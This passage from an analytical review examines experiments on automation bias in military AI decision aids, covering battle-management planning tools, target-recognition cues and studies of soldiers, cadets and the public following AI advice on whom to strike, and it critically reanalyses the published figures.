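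The task in the second sprint, in 2025, was to match weapons to targets. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025) reports that the tools were about as accurate as people and produced recommendations in under ten seconds. In one case, 70% of an algorithm's recommendations were valid, and a single adjustment would have raised that above 90%. Major General Robert Claude was more guarded. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that software produced ten plans in about eight seconds while staff took about 16 minutes to produce three, but not all of the software's plans were workable, and the mistakes were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, Claude gave the example of a weapon with an infrared sensor chosen for a target under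 cloud.

The general's caution is compatible with the official claim about accuracy, because people also produce unworkable plans. Henley's *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, written for the Air Force, describes the third sprint, in which American, Canadian and British operators took about 19 minutes to produce plans, only 48% of which were viable and tactically valid. The best AI tool reached 97%, and the tools were up to 90% faster.

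The gap between 48% and 97% probably overstates the tools' advantage in ordinary work, because it compares human operators in general (48%) with the best of several tools (97%). A fairer comparison would set the best tool against the best crew, or the average tool against the average crew. Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the team behind the experiments, gave further reasons for caution in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026). The organisers deliberately set problems outside the operators' normal training and put the operators under pressure. Operators worked with unclassified stand-ins for their usual data, after reading about 20 pages of new material. The company with the best tool had reformatted all of that material so its software could use it. People also introduced the effects of weather by hand, which limited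 its part in the experiments and may have made a repeat of the infrared mistake less likely to show up.

Even so, if these figures held in practice, an operator who approved every plan from the best tool would have far fewer invalid plans than one who worked alone. Claude's argument for keeping a human in the loop depends on the human noticing the bad plans. But crews who got about half of their own plans wrong on these problems may be poor at spotting subtle flaws in a tool's plans, and the published results do not include how many of the tools' invalid plans operators approved.

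The rate at which operators approve invalid plans matters more when a tool produces more of them. Suppose operators approve 90% of valid plans and 50% of invalid ones. If 70% of a tool's plans are valid, about 19% of approved plans will be invalid. If 97% are valid, fewer than 2% of approved plans will be invalid.

The Air Force has not yet filled the gap. After a larger experiment in May 2026, Ohlund said that analysis was continuing and that early trends showed significantly faster decisions (Host 2026, *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test*). Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, an official account of a later sprint, describes software that gave crews and developers immediate measurements from runs with and without the tools, but it includes no error rates.

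Those paired runs already provide most of what a test of automation bias needs. The organisers could add a few deliberately invalid plans, such as using an infrared weapon against a target under cloud, and count how many the crews approve. The runs without the tools would show how often crews choose the same bad plan on their own.

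## Do target-recognition aids help people who search images and video?

Before a crew can match a weapon to a target, as in the Air Force's experiments, someone has to find the target, often in many hours of video. Target-recognition software draws a box around each shape it has been trained to recognise. It may also add a label, such as "rifle" or "truck", and a score for how well the shape fits that category. Some products also mark things that soldiers must not attack. McLaughlin's news report *Gunning for an edge* (2023) describes Athena AI, an Australian system that can recognise a red cross or a person with raised hands.

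A box drawn around an object helps people find it but can also draw their attention away from everything else, an effect called attentional tunnelling. Michelle Yeh and Christopher Wickens tested this in 2001 with 16 military personnel, who flew a simulated drone while searching for camouflaged targets. Cues marking some of the targets helped participants find expected targets but drew their attention away from unexpected ones. Both effects were weaker when the cues were 75% reliable than when they were always right.

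Yeh and Wickens also worked with James Merlo on Army experiments that compared cues on a helmet-mounted display with cues on a hand-held one. A helmet-mounted display lets the soldier see cues without looking down, but it clutters the view of the scene.

Gardony and colleagues (2022), in *Aided target recognition visual design impacts on cognition in simulated augmented reality*, cite research showing a similar problem in radiology and surgery, where conspicuous marks drew attention away from other important information. Marks also led some people to stop searching too soon, especially when what they were looking for was rare.

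### Helicopter crews in 1994

*Aided Targeting System Simulation Evaluation* (De Maio and Becker, 1994) describes an early Army and NASA simulation that tested target-recognition aids with 12 operational Apache helicopter aviators. In each run, the helicopter rose from behind cover and faced an area with up to 14 military vehicles, along with rocks, cows and wrecks. The aviator had to send a list of the vehicles. With the manual system, aviators steered an infrared camera themselves. With the aided systems, software scanned the area and marked possible targets, using the camera alone or with a radar. Aviators could then take the helicopter back behind cover and check the stored images.

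The helicopter was exposed for an average of 258 seconds with the manual system and between 37 and 61 seconds with the aided ones. Most of that reduction probably came from the automatic scan and the stored images, not from the software recognising vehicles, because a system that recorded the same images without marking anything would have let aviators hide just as soon. Recognition seems to have mattered more for how long the list took. Aviators finished it more than 50 seconds sooner with the combined camera and radar than with either of the other systems. The camera-only version was no faster than searching by hand, partly because it marked more objects that weren't targets.

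Aviators missed only 42 of 3,095 vehicles, and the miss rate did not differ between the systems. This result is better for the aids than it first appears, because De Maio and Becker had programmed the software to miss 40% of vehicles at its strict setting and 10% at its loose one. The software therefore left roughly 600 vehicles unmarked across the aided runs, and aviators must have found more than 90% of them. The students in Skitka's flight simulator missed a far larger share of the events their aid did not announce.

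The aviators had several advantages over those students. They were experienced, had no other task, and could take as long as they liked. The vehicles didn't move and showed up clearly on the infrared images. The software's false detections also did little harm. Aviators sometimes listed a wrecked vehicle as a target, but they were no more likely to list an object that didn't look like a target when the software marked it.

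The few misses do show some narrowing of attention. More than half of the vehicles that aviators missed with the aids had never appeared on their screens, because the software had not marked them and the aviators had not opened that part of the scan. With the manual system, every vehicle they missed had appeared on their screens. Aviators were assigned an area of 270 square degrees. In the sample scans that De Maio and Becker published, they viewed between 48 and just over 100 square degrees with an aid, and between 150 and more than 400 by hand.

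De Maio and Becker blamed the interface for this, so trust in the software may not be the cause. The display showed up to 18 detections as close-up pictures, which aviators could accept or reject with a touch. To look for anything else, they had to step through 92 frames, which they found slow and monotonous. De Maio and Becker recommended wider views that would let crews search quickly. The loose setting also reduced the number of vehicles that aviators never saw, but the extra false detections made the task take longer.

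### A box can be a clue to identity

Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017), in *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, studied software that draws boxes around people without labelling them as friend or enemy. Such software may still detect enemies better than friends, for example because it learned from more pictures of enemy uniforms, in which case a box is evidence that the person is an enemy.

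Suppose a scene contains 100 enemies and 100 friends, and the software marks 90 of the enemies and 60 of the friends. Then 60% of the marked people are enemies, compared with 20% of the unmarked people. A soldier should therefore be more willing to fire at a marked person than at an unmarked one, even though a mark does not establish that someone is an enemy.

Reiner and colleagues had 28 soldiers detect and identify simulated people in a virtual environment, by day and by night, with and without the software. The researchers set the software to favour enemies, friends or neither. The soldiers detected more targets with the software, especially at night, and told friend from enemy better when the software marked a target. Perhaps the marking left them more time to look at the target after finding it.

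The soldiers also changed how readily they identified marked targets as hostile depending on the software's bias, but by less than the odds justified, as people using combat identification aids tend to do. Reiner and colleagues suggest that telling soldiers about a known bias may help. They simulated the aid because, as Motherboard reported, no such aid was ready for individual soldiers. A real system's bias could vary with terrain and clothing, so a briefing might describe it wrongly.

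### Highlights in virtual reality

The US Army wants to put target-recognition software into rifle scopes and head-mounted displays. A paper from its research laboratory (Rexwinkle, Moore and colleagues, 2019) listed gaps in what was known about pairing soldiers with such software. Gardony and colleagues (2022) ran an experiment on one of these gaps, testing whether a less conspicuous highlight avoids attentional tunnelling.

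Forty soldiers in virtual-reality headsets guarded a checkpoint. In each trial one soldier approached, and the participant had to decide from the camouflage pattern whether to shoot or let the soldier pass. Participants also had to report any civilian who appeared in a nearby window. Each participant did 24 trials with a yellow box around the approaching soldier, 24 with a soft yellow glow, and 24 with no highlight. The software wrongly highlighted about a third of the civilians in the street.

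Neither highlight helped participants notice the approaching soldier sooner or identify the soldier more accurately. Participants reported the civilian in the window 87.5% of the time, with no overall difference between the conditions. They found the glow more frustrating than having no highlight, and several said it hurt their eyes.

The experiment was a weak test of both the benefit and the harm. The soldier always came from one of four places, so participants hardly had to search, and the highlight gave no information about identity. The civilian appeared in one of four windows, kept moving, and was there in about 80% of trials. In Yeh and Wickens's experiment, the cues drew attention away from unexpected targets, but these participants expected the civilian. The software always marked the soldier, so the experiment could not show what happens when people rely on the boxes and one is missing.

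A follow-up, *Visualizing Uncertain Real Time Threat Information in Augmented Reality Aided Target Recognition* (Gardony, Whitig and Okano, 2024), added an estimate of how likely the soldier was to be an enemy. The estimate appeared above the box as a bar or a row of ten dots and changed constantly. It was unreliable at first and improved as the soldier came closer. Thirty-six soldiers took part, and the researchers analysed data from 29.

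The estimates did not clearly change the overall error rate, but they seem to have affected decisions about distant soldiers. When the camouflage pattern was unmistakable and participants had only a box, they were cautious about calling anyone an enemy, and about 18% of their "enemy" decisions about soldiers who started far away were wrong. With the dots, the figure was about 33%. Gardony and colleagues conclude that participants trusted the estimate more when the target was hard to see.

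If so, they relied on the estimate when it was least accurate. That may have been reasonable, since their own view was also at its worst, but a third of their decisions to shoot would have killed a friendly soldier. The evidence is uncertain because the ranges of plausible error rates overlap (6% to 34% with the box, 20% to 47% with the dots). A programming error also delayed responses to the distant soldiers by about a second.

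### Shoot-or-not decisions with labelled video

The most direct test of whether labels change decisions to fire comes from the University of New South Wales in Canberra. It began with a pilot study in 2023, which used the real Athena AI and is described in the poster *The Ethics of Vision AI on the Battlefield* (Molloy, Huybers and colleagues, 2023). Role players acted out scenes in front of a camera on a disabled remote-controlled weapon, and officer cadets watched the scenes on a screen and decided whether to fire.

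The pilot suggested the labels had some influence on moral decisions. But according to McLaughlin, participants worked without the AI one day and with it the next, so practice could explain a difference between the two days. The researchers recommended a more controlled experiment and ran it in August and September 2024. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues report the results in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*.

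The participants, 81 cadets at the Australian Defence Force Academy, played a gunner using a remote-controlled weapon to cover colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. They had orders to fire only after positively identifying hostile intent. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds in which an unknown person approached. In one set of clips, the person carried a rifle or a camera and wore military or civilian clothing. In the other, a man or a woman carried a gun or a phone. Firing was correct only if the person had a weapon.

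For this experiment, the researchers made labels that imitated Athena's. A third of the clips had correct labels, a third had wrong ones and a third had none. The labels made no difference in the first round, with 54 cadets. The researchers thought the video might have been too clear, so they blurred and darkened it for a second round with 27 others.

| Correct decisions | Correct label | No label | Wrong label |
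|---|---|---|---|
| Clear video | 78.6% | 78.2% | 75.9% |
| Blurred video | 69.4% | 66.7% | 72.2% |
| Both rounds combined | 75.5% | 74.4% | 74.7% |

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues present the figures in the first two rows as results for the rifle-and-camera clips. However, those figures average 77.6% and 69.4%, exactly the scores the researchers report for all clips, so they almost certainly cover both sets of clips. The combined row is calculated from the first two.

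The researchers found no statistically significant effect of the labels in either round. *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, a shorter article by Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues on the same experiments, concludes that such aids may have little effect when people are confident in what they see.

The experiment was large enough to detect a big effect. Across both rounds, cadets were 0.3 percentage points more accurate with wrong labels than with none. By a simple calculation, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 points worse to 7 points better, though the true interval may differ somewhat because each cadet made 12 decisions. The wrong labels clearly did much less harm than the wrong directives in Skitka's experiment.

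But the design gave cadets little reason to follow the labels. Half of the labels were wrong, so they were no better than chance for telling a rifle from a camera. The researchers had warned the cadets that labels could be inaccurate, and many cadets said they stopped trusting the AI after its first mistake. Ignoring the labels was a good example of calibrated trust. Automation bias is more likely with an aid that is usually right, and Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues recommend 80% reliability in future experiments. The cadets also had 20 seconds, no other task and a continuous view of the scene. People have deferred far more to a talking robot when judging drone images they had seen only briefly.

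The cadets needed help. Most of their mistakes came from shooting the person holding a camera with a long lens. On clips with wrong labels, the researchers' model estimates that cadets watching clear video made the correct decision 94% of the time when a person in military clothing held a rifle, but only 32% of the time when that person held a camera. With blurred video, the figures were 87% and 20%. Correct labels hardly improved these figures. A reliable "camera" label could have prevented many of these shootings if cadets had believed it.

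Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues instead describe the cadets as hesitant to fire. They report that cadets were right 96% of the time when they should have held fire and 69% of the time when they should have fired, which contradicts the model's estimates. The figures would fit the estimates if 96% of decisions to hold fire and 69% of decisions to shoot were correct. Cadets would then have fired in about 68% of the clear clips, although only half showed an armed person.

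After each clip, the cadets rated how the labels had affected them. With blurred video, they reported that a wrong label had affected their decision in about two thirds of cases, usually for the worse, but their accuracy showed no such effect. Their confidence was also high whether or not their decision was correct, so operators' own reports are a poor way to tell whether an aid misled them.

### Is a missed object worse than a wrong label?

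Researchers at Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, have compared types of error in work closer to an image analyst's. They study nuclear safeguards, the checks that countries are using nuclear energy peacefully. The International Atomic Energy Agency is interested in software that could help its staff review surveillance images (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, 2021, *Not All Errors Are Created Equal*).

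Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues (2020) drew marks designed to look like a model's output, instead of using a real algorithm, so they could control exactly which mistakes people saw. In one experiment, 210 people did a standard laboratory search task with marks that were between 50% and 95% accurate. The errors were split equally among missed targets, marks on something that wasn't a target, and cases with both errors. Other participants, including specialists and novices, searched photographs for power plant cooling towers.

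The project's final report, *Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models*, found that some kinds of error harmed performance more than others, and that the size of the harm depended on the model's accuracy. *User Performance Differences in Domain-General and Domain-Specific Interactions with ML* (Gastelum, Divis and colleagues, 2021) found that people also performed differently with the simulated marks in the laboratory task than with the cooling towers. A ranking of errors from simple laboratory images may therefore not hold for satellite photographs.

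Monfort (2017), in *Performance, trust, and workload in an automation-aided visual search task*, questioned whether the 70% reliability break-even point from Wickens and Dixon's pooled studies applied to finding and identifying vehicles. The reliability an aid needed to be useful varied with the task and the measure of performance. In work for an Army night-vision laboratory, Monfort found that unreliable augmented-reality cues impaired some aspects of performance but not others, depending on the kind of error.

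Misses may be harder to correct than wrong labels, partly because a wrong label comes with a box that shows the analyst where to look. In an invented example, a drone video shows 100 vehicles, and the software marks 90 of them but mislabels 9 of those. An analyst who looks at every box might correct 7 of the 9 labels. To find the 10 unmarked vehicles, the analyst has to search the rest of the video and might find only 4 before time runs out. That leaves 2 wrong labels and 6 missed vehicles, although the software made nearly equal numbers of the two errors.

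The software may also miss the most important objects more often than others. Molloy and colleagues warn in a poster that vision software can fail to recognise weapons painted in unusual colours, and the US Army has told soldiers to paint their rifles to make them harder to see. An analyst who has watched the software find hundreds of ordinary rifles may not realise that it misses painted ones.

A wrong label can still do more harm than a miss. If the software misses a missile launcher, the launcher may survive to fire, but if it labels a civilian truck as a launcher, someone may attack the truck. A miss can also endanger civilians if the software marks a launcher but not the people standing beside it. An analyst may then approve a strike without noticing them, much as participants in the Army's gunner experiment overlooked civilians.

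## Do soldiers, cadets and the public follow AI advice on whom to strike?

A wrong label leads to a wrong attack only if the person deciding accepts it. Four sets of experiments since 2022 have tested this with simulated decisions about aircraft, strikes and drone targets, and their results seem to conflict. Members of the public in nine countries often changed their answers after AI advice, while cadets at the US Military Academy changed theirs less often. Israeli military personnel were less willing to approve a strike based on intelligence from AI than from humans. People advised by a talking robot reversed most of the judgments it disagreed with.

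Research on machine advice in general is just as divided. MIT's *How we really judge AI* describes an influential 2015 paper on algorithm aversion, which found that people were less forgiving of an AI's errors than of a person's. A 2019 paper on "algorithm appreciation" found that people preferred AI advice to human advice.

### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

For *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants used the shape of an aircraft's wings, wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They practised on five aircraft with feedback and no time limit, then judged ten more in 7 or 10 seconds each, with parts of the aircraft hidden. After most answers, a "team member" offered an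 identification, and participants could keep their answer or switch.

Horowitz and Kahn randomly varied whether the adviser was an AI algorithm or a human analyst, whether it had been extensively tested and trained or was still in training, and whether its advice was right. In one of the nine conditions, participants got no advice and no chance to change their answer.

The advice was therefore right only about half the time, however Horowitz and Kahn described the adviser. On a question with two possible answers, that is no better than guessing, and such advice contradicts a participant's first answer about half the time, whether that answer is right or wrong. Participants switched answers on 23% of the trials with advice. If they almost never switched when the adviser agreed with them, they switched in about 46% of disagreements.

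Participants deferred to the AI often, but much of that deference may have been sensible. They identified 53% of the practice aircraft correctly, when guessing would have given 50%. People who know they are nearly guessing have good reason to trust an adviser they are told has been tested. People with perfect practice scores changed their answers in about 18% of trials with AI advice, while those who got every practice aircraft wrong did so in more than 25%.

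Participants switched their answers most often to follow the human analyst when the adviser was well tested, but switched more often for the AI than for the human when the adviser was still in training. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people expect a half-trained algorithm to make fewer mistakes than a half-trained person.

### The curve

Their main hypothesis was that people's trust in AI depends on how much they already know about it. People who know nothing about AI would be wary of it, people who know a little would trust it too much, and people who know a lot would trust it about the right amount. The hypothesis draws on the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their knowledge.

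To test this, Horowitz and Kahn gave each participant an "AI background" score between 0 and 1, based on quiz questions, exposure to news about AI, programming experience and use of AI applications. They then modelled the chance of switching after AI advice with a term for the score, b, and one for its square, which allows the line to bend. Leaving out the other factors in the model, the equation is

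log-odds of switching = constant + 1.289b − 1.547b²

The estimated chance of switching was 20% for people with no background, peaked at 25%, and fell to 16% at the top of the scale.

The rise is small, and the fall is less certain. The equation peaks at b = 1.289/(2 × 1.547), or about 0.42, but three quarters of participants scored below about 0.31. The 16% matches the equation's value at a score of 1, but nobody scored above 0.9, where the equation gives about 19%. People with the most AI background therefore switched about as often as people with none. The unadjusted averages also rise and then fall, but they peak earlier, at a score of about 0.2.

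The curve also describes switching, which can correct a mistake or cause one. Horowitz and Kahn's appendix has more direct evidence on decision quality. Among participants who did poorly during practice, the share of switches that led to the right answer rose from about 50% for those with little AI background to nearly 70% for those with the most. This suggests that people who knew more about AI were better at choosing when to take its advice. But Horowitz and Kahn did not assign people to learn about AI, so those with more background may also have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they did the task.

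### The same task at West Point

Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, ran the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the 2022 nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

To measure automation bias, the researchers used only trials with AI advice from the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the answer. They counted automation bias when someone switched from a correct answer to the AI's wrong one. This is a good measure because the first answer shows what the participant chose without the AI's advice.

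The public showed automation bias on 9.0% of trials and the cadets on 3.9%. A second pair of reported figures, 18.2% and 8.3%, differs almost entirely because it uses different denominators.

| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Easier trials with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Switches to wrong advice | 143 | 20 |
| Switches as a share of all these trials | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Switches as a share of trials with wrong advice (about half of the total) | about 18% | about 8% |
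| Adjusted estimate for trials with wrong advice | 18.2% | 8.3% |

The smaller figures include trials on which the AI was right, when there was no wrong advice to follow. The larger ones better measure how often people accept a bad recommendation, because they come from a regression on 870 trials with wrong advice. The regression adjusts for practice scores, AI background, trust in AI, age and sex. The 95% confidence intervals are 15.0% to 21.3% for the public and 4.4% to 12.1% for the cadets.

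Even the larger figures include trials on which the participant's first answer was already wrong and matched the advice. The public probably had more of these trials, because they identified 52% of the practice aircraft correctly, compared with 77% for the cadets. If their first answers on the easier trials were about as accurate as in practice, wrong advice contradicted a correct answer on roughly 414 of the public's trials and 199 of the cadets'. The public would then have switched to the wrong answer on about 35% of those trials and the cadets on about 10%. On this rough estimate, the gap between the groups is wider than in either pair of published figures.

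### Why did the cadets do better?

Kahn and colleagues think military education and experience with AI may explain the difference, but they say they can't prove it. A simpler explanation may be that the cadets, who were much better at identifying aircraft in practice, had less reason to defer to the AI. The regression adjusts for practice scores and shows no significant link between them and following wrong advice, but a score based on five aircraft is a noisy measure of skill.

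The cadets all attended one American academy, while the public came from nine countries. Of the 529 cadets invited, 236 completed the survey, in return for a tiny amount of course credit, so they may have been unusually willing to make an effort. The surveys were also three years apart, and in that time AI chatbots came into everyday use. Kahn and colleagues argue that this matters little, because identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology and the average person still knows little about AI. They are right that identifying aircraft doesn't depend on such knowledge, but deciding whether to believe an algorithm may. Ordinary American students surveyed in 2025 would have been a much better comparison group.

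The curve from the nine-country survey does not explain the cadets' advantage either. Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets are further along it, since their average AI background score was 0.41, compared with 0.25 for the public. But 0.41 is almost exactly at the peak of the fitted curve, where people switch most. (Kahn and colleagues weighted the parts of the score differently, but the original weights would put the cadets at about 0.39.) The cadets are past the peak only on the unadjusted averages. In the regression, AI background was not significantly related to following wrong advice.

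Cadets switched more often when told the adviser had been extensively tested (8.5% of trials) than when told it had not (4.6%), while young members of the public switched at nearly the same rate in both cases (11.7% and 11.4%). These rates are about half of those in the paper's summary tables, which give 14% for cadets and 23% for the public overall. Kahn and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy.

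They interpret the cadets' response as a sign of calibrated trust. It was reasonable given what the cadets knew, but in this experiment the "extensively tested" advisers were right no more often than the others. Cadets who respond to claims about testing will do well if the claims are accurate and badly if an aid was tested in conditions unlike those where they use it.

### Did both groups reject good advice?

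Kahn and colleagues also report algorithm aversion on 45.1% of the public's trials and 44.4% of the cadets'. They conclude that both groups were more likely to reject good advice than to accept bad advice, and that whatever protects cadets from automation bias doesn't make them more willing to follow correct advice.

The counts behind these percentages can't support that conclusion. The AI was right on about half of the trials, or roughly 796 for the public and 258 for the cadets. Kahn and colleagues count 718 and 229 cases of aversion, equal to about 90% of the trials with correct advice in each group. Participants can reject correct advice only if their first answer was wrong. If all these cases were real rejections, both groups' first answers would have been wrong about 90% of the time, far worse than guessing, but the cadets had been right on 77% of the practice aircraft.

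The count must therefore include trials in which the first answer already matched the AI's. A cadet who identified the aircraft correctly, saw that the AI gave the same answer, and kept it would count as averse to algorithms.

This also explains why the two groups' figures are nearly identical. Half of the advice was correct and most people kept their answers, so almost any group would score a little under 50%. Real aversion was possible only when the first answer was wrong and the AI was right. Judging by practice scores, that happened on about 60 of the cadets' trials and 380 of the public's. Kahn and colleagues could find the true rate from those trials. They acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer, but this problem is more basic.

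The automation bias figures are unaffected, because a participant can only switch to wrong advice after disagreeing with it. Algorithm aversion may still be a serious problem in practice. Kahn and colleagues cite the USS Vincennes's attack on an Iranian airliner. In their account, the crew was under extreme stress and rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian.

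### Approving strikes with a replica targeting system

The largest experiments with military participants appear in *Black Box Warfare*, which Yahli Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026. They built a replica of an AI system used in real targeting and ran two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel in total.

According to the summary in Shereshevsky (2026), *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI system, especially when the strike would cause high collateral damage. The gap disappeared when the researchers gave participants more detailed information. Schneier's (2026) blog post *AI for Military Support* reproduces the article's abstract, and a commenter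 there who had read the full article said that the second experiment showed three points of source data for each strike.

The researchers describe the lower approval as algorithm aversion, and Shereshevsky writes that they found no evidence of automation bias. The project's plan, University of Haifa's *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, was to test whether personnel defer more to AI or human intelligence. Neither the plan nor Shereshevsky's summary mentions trials in which participants could have found a recommendation to be wrong. Without such trials, the experiments measure people's willingness to approve strikes and not how often they make mistakes, which limits what they can show about automation bias.

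Suppose that officers approve 70% of the strikes human analysts recommend and 60% of those an AI recommends, and that one in ten of the AI's recommendations identifies the wrong person.

| | Officers who don't spot errors | Officers who often spot errors |
|---|---|---|
| Correct AI recommendations approved | 60% | 64% |
| Wrong AI recommendations approved | 60% | 24% |
| All AI recommendations approved | 60% | 60% |
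| Wrong strikes approved, per 100 AI recommendations | 6 | 2.4 |

Both groups are more cautious with the AI than with human analysts, by the same amount. But the officers in the first column approve wrong recommendations as readily as right ones. If their screens showed evidence of the error, that is automation bias, and comparing approval rates would not reveal it.

It is also unclear whether the lower approval was a mistake. If participants had reason to think the AI was less reliable than an intelligence officer, they were right to ask for more evidence before approving a strike that might kill many civilians. Shereshevsky calls the work a single study with clear limitations and urges caution about its findings.

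The same doubt applies to the effect of the extra detail. According to the abstract, it promoted more thoughtful evaluation of the AI's recommendations. That may be true, but Tatasciore's research group found that showing an aid's reasoning mostly led people to accept more good advice and rarely made them better at rejecting bad advice. If the same happened with targeting, the extra detail would raise approval of wrong strikes along with right ones. Adding a few recommendations that conflict with the source data would show which is true, and the replica system already seems suited to this.

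The article discussed in Schneier's post also cites reports about Lavender, an Israeli system that identified more than 37,000 targets in Gaza. Many operators reportedly approved its suggestions in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports of decisions made in seconds were probably wrong, and that the use of Lavender reflected how much confidence commanders required before a strike. The experiments can't settle this dispute because answering a survey differs from approving targets all day.

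Officers may also authorise more strikes with AI even if they are more reluctant to approve its recommendations. Shereshevsky gives the example of a human process that finds 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system that generates 50 a day. Officers who approved 80% of the human process's targets would authorise 80 strikes a year, while officers who approved only 50% of the AI system's would authorise more than 9,000.

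### What military participants say about trusting AI

Surveys also suggest that military people are not eager to hand decisions over to AI. *AI, Trust, and the War Room* (Lushenko, 2025) reports a conjoint experiment in the US military. In a conjoint experiment, participants compare or rate descriptions that differ in several features at once, which lets the researcher estimate how much each feature matters. Lushenko found that trust in AI for strategic-level deliberations depended on a combination of technical, operational and oversight considerations. Lushenko and Robert Sparrow had earlier surveyed US cadets about AI in future wars. Kahn and colleagues summarise this work as showing that some military groups trust AI in theory but are conservative about how armed forces should use and oversee it.

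In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical military decisions, participants received advice from either a robot or a human. Those advised by the robot often questioned its moral authority, and one wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None reported following its advice blindly.

These statements about trust may not predict what people do with a particular recommendation. Few people would say they follow a machine blindly, even if they do, and the Australian cadets' own reports of how video labels had affected them did not match their accuracy.

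### A robot that disagreed at random

The strongest deference appears in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). In the first experiment, 135 participants each completed 12 trials. In each trial, they saw eight aerial images for 0.65 seconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with an ally symbol. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember whether it had shown enemies or civilian allies and rate their confidence.

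A humanoid robot, either in the room or projected on a screen, then gave its opinion. It had told participants that it was programmed to process images but could make mistakes, and had stressed that the decision was theirs. It agreed or disagreed with them at random. Participants then answered again, rated their confidence again, and decided whether to fire a missile. To make them take the task seriously, the researchers had reminded them that mistakes could kill children.

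Participants kept their answer 98.8% of the time when the robot agreed, but reversed their identification 58.3% of the time when it disagreed. In 61.9% of cases of disagreement, their decision about the missile went against their first identification. Their first answers were 72.1% accurate, but accuracy fell to 53.8%, barely better than guessing, after the robot disagreed. Whether the robot was in the room or on a screen made no difference to these decisions. In a second experiment, which used only virtual robots, participants again reversed most of their decisions when the robot disagreed, and they trusted the most humanlike version slightly more than the least humanlike.

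Participants still relied partly on their own judgment. If their first answers were as accurate on the trials where the robot disagreed as they were overall, the published averages imply that on those trials they reversed about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones. They also reversed more often when they were less sure. Their initial confidence averaged 49 out of 100 on answers they reversed and 66 on those they kept despite the robot's disagreement.

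Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, which is accurate in that the robot's opinions were worthless. But participants could not discover this, because they never learned whether they or the robot had been right. They were relying on their memory of an image they had seen for less than a second, and their initial confidence averaged only 55 out of 100. Someone in that position who believes that the robot processes images well should often defer to it.

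Whether this counts as automation bias is also debatable, since participants could check the advice only against their own memory. The experiment does clearly show that a confident-sounding machine with no useful information can make people much less accurate. When the robot agreed with them, participants also became about 16 points more confident, although its agreement was no evidence that they were right.

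### How these results fit together

Much of the difference between the experiments depends on how good people's own evidence was when the advice arrived. Participants who had only a fleeting memory of the image switched to the adviser's answer in 58% of disagreements. In the nine-country survey, participants had 7 to 10 seconds to judge a partly hidden aircraft and switched in about 46%. Cadets were better at the same task and switched in about 28% of disagreements, if their overall switching rate of 14% is right. In Dobos and colleagues' experiment, Australian cadets watched the person approaching for up to 20 seconds, and wrong labels made no measurable difference. The comparison is rough, because the participants, the advisers and the warnings about errors also differed.

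Participants in the Israeli experiments had to judge whether a strike was worth the expected civilian deaths, which is a moral question. An aircraft is either friendly or hostile, and people can readily believe that software can identify it correctly. A recent meta-analysis of 163 studies, described in the MIT article, may be useful here. Its researchers tried to reconcile aversion to AI with appreciation of it by looking at how capable people think the AI is and whether they think the task calls for personal treatment. Identifying an aircraft seems to need only capability, while many people would want a person to decide whether to accept civilian deaths.

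People may also respond differently to advice to fire and advice to hold fire. Holbrook's participants were more likely to reverse an "enemy" identification than an "ally" one, which the researchers attribute to a reluctance to kill, even in a simulation. The Israeli participants had to decide whether to approve a strike, so the same reluctance would have made them less likely to follow the recommendation. A person could readily follow an AI's advice to hold fire but hesitate when it recommends a strike that would kill civilians.

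The experiments also compare AI advice against different baselines. Holbrook and colleagues compared people's answers before and after the robot's advice, while the Israeli researchers compared intelligence from an AI with intelligence from humans. For example, someone who deferred to a human adviser in 65% of disagreements and to an AI in 55% would be averse to the AI relative to the human, but would still abandon more than half of their own answers when the AI disagreed, including many that were right. The nine-country survey offers some support for this, since participants switched most often for a well-tested human analyst but still switched often for the AI.

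Participants in the aircraft and robot experiments all committed to an answer before they saw the advice, which may also have affected how often they followed it. Dzindolet's work on the camouflaged-soldier task suggests that people rely more on an aid when its answer comes first. When a targeting system proposes a strike, the officer sees its answer first and may never form an independent one. The cadets, who rarely followed wrong advice, could therefore follow it more often with a system like that.

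## Why are some people more prone to automation bias than others?

An average can hide large differences between people. If a group follows half of an aid's wrong recommendations, every operator may be following about half of them, or half of the operators may be following all of them and the rest none. An armed force would do best to change the aid in the first case, but in the second it could change who operates the aid or how it trains operators.

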